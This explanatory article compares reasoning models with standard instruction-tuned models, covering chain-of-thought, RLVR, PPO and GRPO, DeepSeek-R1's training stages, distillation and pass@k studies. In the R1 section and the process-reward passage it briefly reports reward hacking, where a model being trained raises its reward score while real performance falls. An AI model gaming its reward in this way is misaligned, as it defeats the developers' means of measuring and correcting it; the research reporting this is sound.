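# Reasoning models and standard language models: what reasoning training changes and what it leaves unchanged

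## What counts as a reasoning model, and how it can be compared with a standard one

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Most of that training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and programming tasks. OpenAI introduced the best-known early example, o1, in September 2024, and by late 2026 the strongest models on the market had this kind of working built in. Reasoning models score far higher than earlier language models on tests of mathematics, code and science, but researchers disagree about why. The training may make a model more reliable over many steps, give it new abilities, or mostly make its existing abilities easier to use. Much of the disagreement depends on what a reasoning model is compared with.

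### From next-token prediction to the reasoning trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. For a question x and an output of T tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

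P(output | x) = P(o₁ | x) × P(o₂ | x, o₁) × … × P(o_T | x, o₁, …, o_T₋₁)

Each token depends on the question and on every token before it, so whatever the model has already written becomes input for what follows.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it on example answers and human preferences so that it follows requests, a step called instruction tuning. "Standard model" here means an instruction-tuned model that has had no training aimed at long reasoning.

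Writing out intermediate steps can help a model reach the right answer. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a model answering a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt contained only a final answer, the model replied 27, which is wrong. When the example spelled out its steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The 3 was already in the text when the model reached the last addition.

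The gain did not come simply from producing more tokens. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, and accuracy stayed about where it was with direct answers. It also stayed there when the steps came after the answer. Size mattered too: the benefit appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. (Small models have since become much better at this, as later results show.)

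A standard model can write a reasoning trace if someone asks for one. A reasoning model differs in that its training makes long traces habitual and useful.

After the 2022 work on prompting, users routinely told models to think step by step, and the software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. The new element in o1 was its training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning models along with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described a training method of this kind in detail. By 2026 reasoning had become a setting inside general-purpose models. OpenAI's developer documentation lists effort levels from "none" to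 "max", though a given model may not support all of them, and says that the reasoning for one request can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

### What "more reliable" could mean

The claim that reasoning models are better at many-step inference bundles together several claims that need different tests.

One way a reasoning model can outperform a standard one is by being right more often in a single attempt, which is usually measured by pass@1. The software samples tokens at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Testers therefore run each problem several times, take the share of correct attempts, and average those shares over all the problems. A model that solves one problem in three runs out of four and another in one run out of four has a pass@1 of 50% across the two.

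Another claim is that reasoning models stay correct over more steps. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, the task succeeds about 90% of the time. The same improvement would hardly show on a task of five steps. This calculation is simplified, because real steps are not independent and a model that checks its work can recover from an error, but it explains why a score on short problems is a poor guide to performance on long ones. Testing the claim requires problems whose length the tester can vary.

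A stronger claim is that reasoning training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Pass@1 cannot test this claim, because it also rises when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 100 attempts to 80 in 100. Researchers therefore also count the problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, which is called pass@k.

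### Three comparisons and what each one mixes together

Most people see reasoning and standard models compared as products. OpenAI, for example, compared o1 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. In the announcement's appendix, GPT-4o has a pass@1 of 9.3% (12% in the main text) and o1 has 74.4%. These scores are useful to a customer choosing between the two, but they are poor evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because the products may also differ in size, pretraining data and instruction tuning. The announcement does not state whether they share a base model. OpenAI also ran o1 at its maximum computing allowance for each answer.

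Testing one model before and after training removes most of those differences. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Here the training caused the gain. But it started from a base model rather than a standard one, and it rewarded the layout of the response as well as the correctness of the answer, so some of the 62 points may come from learning to put the answer where the checker looks for it. The responses also grew much longer during training, so the gain reflects both better use of each token and the use of many more tokens.

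A fairer test of reasoning training against ordinary tuning trains copies of one model in different ways. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. It trained each copy on 80,000 mathematics examples. One copy learned to imitate short solutions, another learned to imitate long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and a third learned from a mixture of the two, with a control in the prompt to switch between styles. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems that are generally easier than those in AIME.

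| Training examples | Thinking | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens per answer | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short solutions | none | 53.1% | 430 | 2.3% | 583 |
| Long traces | always | 86.7% | 4,341 | 33.3% | 12,325 |
| Mixture | on | 86.1% | 4,539 | 29.3% | 12,615 |
| Mixture | off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 5.0% | 854 |

The copy trained on traces scored more than 30 points higher on both tests than the copy trained on short solutions, but its outputs were ten to twenty times as long. Both copies were trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning, so the result covers only part of how developers train commercial models. The two sets of examples also came from different sources, so they may differ in quality as well as length.

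The remaining comparison uses a single trained model and switches its thinking mode on and off. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Qwen3, Alibaba's next family of models. With thinking on, the model writes its trace between two markers and then answers. With thinking off, the prompt template supplies the markers with nothing between them, and the model continues from there. The weights are the same in both modes, so a tester can see how the trace affected the answer to each question. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, switching thinking on in Qwen3-8B turned a wrong answer into a right one for 11.7% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one for 7.5%.

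This design isolates the effect of the written trace. It cannot measure how reasoning training changed the weights, because both sides of the comparison have had that training. The evidence is against treating the "off" side as a stand-in for a standard model, though people often do.

### Thinking switched off is not a standard model

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two common ways to suppress the reasoning trace: leave the thinking block empty, or fill it with a statement that the thinking is over. Models often still reason in the part of the response meant for the answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that models made to skip the block matched or beat the same models using it, once they had enough attempts at each problem.

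Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, measured how much the two modes differ. They compared Qwen3-4B with thinking off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a standard model, counting tokens and "reflective" words such as "wait" and "hmm". On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B averaged 12,506 tokens per answer, against 1,729 for the standard model. On MATH500, the figures were 1,583 and 703. The standard model wrote no reflective words, while Qwen3-4B averaged 0.17 per AIME answer with thinking off and about 98 with thinking on.

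This comparison is weak on its own. The two models come from different generations, so it has the same faults as any comparison between products. The lengths are also unstable, because the 2025 study by largely the same team recorded 5,022 tokens for Qwen3-4B with thinking off on the same exam. That study also used another language model to classify the thinking-off answers of three Qwen3 models, and 92–100% were classified as containing reasoning. But it included no answers from a standard model in this test, and answers from a standard model that sets out its steps might well have been classified the same way.

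The copies of Qwen2.5-7B in the table above give better evidence because they share a starting point. With thinking off, the copy trained on the mixture wrote nearly seven times as many tokens on MATH500 as the copy trained only on short solutions, and scored 24 points higher. Its MATH500 answers contained 64,622 reflective words in total, while the other copy's contained none. On AIME the modes separated far better, with the mixture-trained copy writing 854 tokens against the other's 583 and using a single reflective word. How much reasoning leaks into the thinking-off mode therefore depends on the task, and it also depends on the training recipe. Wang and colleagues reduced the leak sharply by teaching reasoning first and the switch afterwards, using more thinking-off examples, and giving each mode different questions.

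*Path-Lock Expert* tries to separate the two modes inside the network. In each layer, the researchers replaced the feed-forward block, which holds a large share of a model's parameters, with two copies, one for each mode. The control in the prompt selected which copy ran. Both modes still shared the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The researchers trained this divided network and an ordinary one on the same examples, starting from the same Qwen3 checkpoint. On AIME 2024 with thinking off, the divided network averaged 0.35 reflective words per answer, compared with 6.01 for the ordinary one. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 4,101 tokens instead of 8,665, and its accuracy was higher, at 45% instead of 35%. Shared parameters thus account for much of the reasoning behavior that leaks into answers with thinking off in this model. Some of the leak remained after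 the split, and more remained when the starting checkpoint was itself a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the shared attention layers are responsible for what remains.

Results for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B show how much the choice of baseline matters. On AIME 2024, the model scored 68% with thinking on and 23% with thinking off, a gap of 45 points. Alibaba also released a separate version with no thinking mode, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored 63%. Using that version as the baseline would shrink the gap to 5 points. But it still reasoned at length, averaging 9,932 tokens per answer, so a product's name is not enough to establish that it is a standard model. Its later training also differed from the original model's, so neither gap measures the effect of reasoning training.

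A model's behaviour with thinking off also changes when developers train it in that mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct mathematics answers with thinking off. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but average length rose from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and reflective words from 1.3 to 13 per answer. Before this training, the model already scored 74% with thinking on. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested three hybrid models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and attributed between 42% and 79% of such gains to the return of thinking-mode behaviour. An empty thinking block evidently suppresses much of a model's reasoning ability without removing it.

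All these models are small and have open weights, and even this imperfect test cannot be run on the strongest systems of late 2026. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that do not allow thinking to be switched off, although the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 allows it at all but the two highest effort levels. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do not accept the "none" setting, and Google Cloud says that thinking cannot be switched off in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies also do not release the base models or the raw traces. Outsiders can compare one product with another, or compare more reasoning with less by lowering the effort setting on a single product, but lowering it never reduces the reasoning to zero.

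## How the two kinds of training work

Developers of the strongest commercial models have not published their training recipes, but developers of open-weight models have published theirs in some detail. Instruction tuning and reasoning training both start from a base model and change the probabilities it assigns to tokens. They differ in who writes the text the model learns from and in how that text is judged.

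### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning usually begins with imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes a good answer y to a prompt x, and the training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that answer more probable. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, the sum runs over all its tokens, and P_θ is the probability that the model gives to a token. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Pretraining minimises the same loss over whole documents, whereas instruction tuning applies it only to the response, as *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains. Every token of the response counts equally, and the model learns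 incorrect examples as readily as correct ones.

After imitation comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes its training. OpenAI first had GPT-3 imitate answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of many further prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The reward model gives each response a single number r(x, y). For a pair of responses in which people preferred y_w to y_l, its loss is

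−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If one response scores 2 points higher, for example, the predicted probability that people will prefer it is 88%.

In the last step the model writes its own responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ]

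E stands for the average over prompts and sampled responses. π is the policy, the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model in training, and π_SFT is the same model at the end of imitation training. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from π_SFT, and β sets the size of the penalty. OpenAI added this term because a policy can learn to score higher on the reward model without getting any better. The reward model only approximated human preferences, which were themselves inconsistent, since the contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

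Neither step aims directly at correct derivations, and an instruction-tuned model can score below its own base model on mathematics. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, January 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. With no worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the instruction-tuned version about 58%. With eight worked examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%, so instruction tuning had left most of the ability in place but changed which prompts brought it out.

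The design favours the base models. Munjal and colleagues started each of the base models' 20 attempts with a different first token, while the instruction-tuned models sampled in the ordinary way and may have repeated themselves. Pass@20 also counts a problem as solved whether one attempt is correct or all 20 are, so it doesn't measure gains in consistency. The result does not hold everywhere, since instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH500 from 29.0% to 67.2%. Still, when a reasoning model beats its instruction-tuned counterpart, some of the lead may come from ability that the base model already had.

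### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, keeps InstructGPT's last step but replaces the learned reward model with a program. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model works through the additions and writes its final answer in a box. A simple pattern-matching rule finds the box and compares its contents with 77. For programming problems the verifier runs the model's code on a set of unit tests. One round of training goes as follows:

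1. The training software picks a batch of problems.
2. The current model writes a group of separate answers to each problem, sampling tokens at random so that the answers differ.
3. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The learning algorithm turns the rewards into weights, positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for those that did worse.
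5. An update to the parameters makes the positively weighted answers more probable and the others less so, and the next round starts from the changed model.

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a problem from the training set, y is an answer that the model with parameters θ samples, and r(x, y) is the verifier's 0 or 1. With rewards of this kind, J(θ) is simply the model's average pass@1 on the training problems. A higher pass@1 is therefore what RLVR should produce if it works at all. Whether a model also comes to solve problems that it could not solve in many attempts is a separate matter, which repeated-sampling studies address.

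The verifier is an ordinary program, so nobody can differentiate through it to find out how the parameters should change. Reinforcement learning gets round this with the formula

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Wrong answers have r = 0, so they add nothing to the update, which becomes the imitation update from instruction tuning applied to the model's own correct answers. In this simplest form, the two kinds of training are closely related, but RLVR doesn't need anyone to write solutions, and the solutions it trains on change as the model changes.

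Lambert also says that instruction tuning takes one or two passes over the data, while RLVR can take hundreds or thousands. But OpenAI made 16 passes when it trained InstructGPT to imitate example responses, and DeepSeek reports only 1.6 for R1-Zero, its first large reasoning model.

### PPO, GRPO and the group with no correct answer

The simple formula is too noisy for large models. A reward of 1 on an easy problem provides little information, because the model would probably have solved the problem anyway, and one unlucky batch can make the model much worse. Practical algorithms therefore weight each token by its advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and limit how much one batch can change the model.

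Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, does the limiting by clipping. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed that training maximise

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

In a language model, t is the position of a token, and Aₜ is its advantage. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer, so it starts at 1. The clip function returns ρₜ if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer limit otherwise. With ε = 0.2, making a token with a positive advantage more probable stops improving the objective once the ratio reaches 1.2, and making a token with a negative advantage less probable stops improving it once the ratio falls to 0.8. The objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so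 that training can still correct a token whose probability has moved the wrong way. In Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

PPO estimates the advantage with a value model, another network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. In a language model, this network is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and compute. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the 2025 Nature version of DeepSeek's paper, this prediction is especially hard for long traces because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

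DeepSeek instead used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. For G answers to one problem, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then maximises

J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β D_KL ) ]

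Here ρᵢ is the probability ratio for the whole of answer i. D_KL is a penalty that estimates how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β is again its weight.

Suppose the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the 8 is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If 7 are correct, each has an advantage of about +0.38. GRPO therefore gives correct answers the most weight when the model rarely produces them.

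If all 8 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so every advantage is exactly zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, and the same happens when all 8 answers are right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all the attempts in a group of G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and for one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts, 98% do. The model can't learn from a problem it never solves, however long training runs, unless training on other problems first enables it to solve that one occasionally.

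GRPO's advantage over PPO seems to be mainly practical. DeepSeek compared the two on competition mathematics with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after tuning.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. One of them, R1-Zero, is the closest example of RLVR on its own. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped imitation training because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could find. The prompt asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between its own markers. One reward checked the answer and another, with equal weight, checked the layout. Each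 training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

This run raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also lengthened steadily, from hundreds of tokens into the thousands, although training did not reward length directly. GRPO lengthens responses whenever longer attempts at a question are correct more often than shorter ones. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000, and Guo and colleagues present a passage full of it as an "aha moment". But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so some of the surge may just reflect longer outputs.

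R1-Zero's habits came partly from its base model. According to the supplement, that model's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 appeared. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models had not improved AIME scores, as the outputs grew longer but became repetitive. RLVR evidently needs a sufficiently capable base model, though the Qwen result suggests that size is not the only factor.

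R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed Chinese with English and did poorly at open-ended tasks. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. The researchers collected thousands of correct traces from R1-Zero, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a conversational first-person style, and trained the base model to imitate them. The result was a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. Dev1 went through RLVR, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language, and became Dev2.
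3. DeepSeek sampled many answers from Dev2, kept the correct ones and added material on writing, factual questions and similar tasks. It then trained the base model afresh on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, which produced Dev3.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined verifiers with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and produced R1.

The table shows the scores at each stage and, for comparison, those of DeepSeek-V3, the standard model built on the same base. LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and IF-Eval tests how well a model follows formatting instructions. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model judges answers to open-ended questions.

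| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 59.1 | 86.1 | 70.0 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | 78.1 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training Dev1 to imitate a small set of tidied-up traces left it almost 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, and RLVR recovered most of that loss. R1-Zero, trained without imitation, finished within 2 points of R1 on AIME and ahead of it on GPQA. The later stages mostly turned a strong but awkward problem-solver into a usable model. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is fairer than comparing o1 with GPT-4o, because R1 and V3 share a base model. R1 doubled V3's AIME score and scored slightly lower on following formatting instructions.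 But R1 also wrote far more, averaging 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 competition problems, from under 7,000 on simple problems to over 18,000 on the hardest.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. In a trial with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well in ways that have little to do with what the reward was meant to measure.

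### Distillation and the recipes of 2026

Small models can learn long reasoning with less compute through distillation, which trains them to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model. Distillation uses the same loss as instruction tuning, and only the example answers differ. DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models this way on R1's set of 800,000 examples, with two or three passes over the data and no reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%.

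DeepSeek tried both RLVR and distillation from R1 on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 training steps, the RLVR version scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%, though the comparison leaves out the cost of first training the teacher. It makes sense that a weak model gains more from a teacher. Under RLVR, it gets no signal from a problem it always fails, whereas a teacher's trace supplies a correct next token at every position. A distilled model can therefore learn methods and facts it would never have found through its own attempts, so results on distilled models are weak evidence of what RLVR can add.

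By late 2026 at least some developers combined the two methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming, agent tasks and other areas, each with imitation followed by GRPO. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, which took the place of a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself. At each position in that text, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with each teacher's, and minimises

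L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ )

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is teacher i and wᵢ is the weight of that teacher. D_KL here is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the student's probability times the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree completely. The student thus gets a correction at every token of its own attempts, where RLVR would give it one number for the whole answer. According to DeepSeek, this avoids the loss of performance that often comes with merging weights or with mixed reinforcement learning.

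The reasoning-effort setting also comes partly from training. DeepSeek trained specialists with different length penalties and context limits, then combined them. The highest setting adds an instruction to be thorough.

Other work from 2026 supports this. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls RLVR the standard way to turn a base model into a strong reasoner in one domain, and looks for a way to merge the resulting specialist models with less compute. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists another recipe, Nemotron-Cascade 2, that combines reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation across domains. These are open-weight projects, but the makers of the leading closed models have not published recipes this detailed.

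### What the training leaves alone, and what the reward never checks

Neither RLVR nor distillation changes the model's architecture. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, whose 32 layers and 32 attention heads follow the ordinary Llama design. A reasoning model still produces one token at a time. It gains no separate memory or built-in logic checker, and its only extra working space is the trace.

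RLVR also adds almost no outside knowledge to the model. The verifier's verdict on each answer carries at most one bit of information. R1-Zero's whole run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, so the verdicts carried at most about 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. RLVR must therefore rely mostly on what the model learned in pretraining, though it may combine or access that material in new ways. This does not apply to R1's imitation stages, which included factual question-answering.

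This kind of reward, called an outcome reward, depends only on the final answer, so a trace with two errors that cancel out earns 1, while a sound derivation with a slip in the last line earns 0. GRPO then gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a false start in a correct answer becomes more probable along with the step that solved the problem. Over many samples, useful steps should appear more often in correct answers and gain more, but this isn't guaranteed for any single trace. Lucky guesses can also earn the reward. About 22,000 of R1's training questions were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, on which a blind guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them. Some models even improve under spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness, and controlled training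 experiments help explain why.

An alternative is a process reward, which scores each step of the working. A process reward model estimates whether the latest step in a partial solution is right, so the policy can learn where an answer went wrong. DeepSeek tried this and gave it up for three reasons, which the supplement sets out. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels do not scale. Third, the policy can exploit weaknesses in a learned judge, which is known as reward hacking, so developers have to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek did find process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search. It also cautioned that its failures did not show that the approach could not work.

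Developers have since gone back to using learned judges for tasks that no simple program can check. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the model itself grades answers to such tasks against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to grade. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human labels. But a model that grades work like its own may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

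## Repeated-sampling studies: does the training make more problems solvable?

RLVR trains a model directly for higher pass@1, so a rise in pass@1 does not show that the model has learned to solve anything new. To look for new abilities, researchers give a model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compare the sets of problems it solves at least once. The best-known such study found that RLVR tends to shrink that set. Later studies dispute how widely that result applies and how to interpret it.

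### Pass@k and coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems. Testers don't know p. They could make k attempts and note whether one succeeds, but that gives a noisy result. Instead they generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

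pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. For example, if 1 of 4 attempts is correct, 3 of the 6 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average. Substituting c/n for p in the first formula would give an estimate that is too low on average.

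Large values of k matter because a few attempts can easily miss rare successes. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 256. Researchers therefore usually use pass@k at a large k to estimate coverage, the set of problems a model can solve within a fixed number of attempts. The estimate is uncertain because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence), and one that fails 8,192 times in a row could have a rate as high as about 0.04%.

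Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one while it loses the other:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

On a single attempt, the trained model is more than seven times as likely as the base model to be right. It stays ahead with up to 13 attempts per problem, but the base model leads with 14 or more.

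### The crossing curves

In April 2025 Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across a wide range of open-weight models. Most of the trained models came from public RLVR projects:

| Task | Starting models | RLVR projects | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen2.5-7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
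| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics runs started from base models. Runs in other areas started from instruction-tuned or distilled models, because RLVR on a base model tends to be unstable there.

Both models in each pair got the same prompt without worked examples, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage. The researchers used a sampling temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Mathematics answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The researchers made up to 128 attempts at each problem on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on the small AIME and AMC sets.

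At k = 1, the RLVR models scored higher than their base models on every test. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The Oat-Zero and DAPO models led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at first, but their base models overtook them too. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

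The models solved mostly the same problems before and after training. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a listed range of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained programming model solved one problem that the original model did not, and failed to solve four that the original model did.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and 821 more held back for testing. These runs give a milder picture. The table follows one GRPO run:

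| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems | pass@256, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

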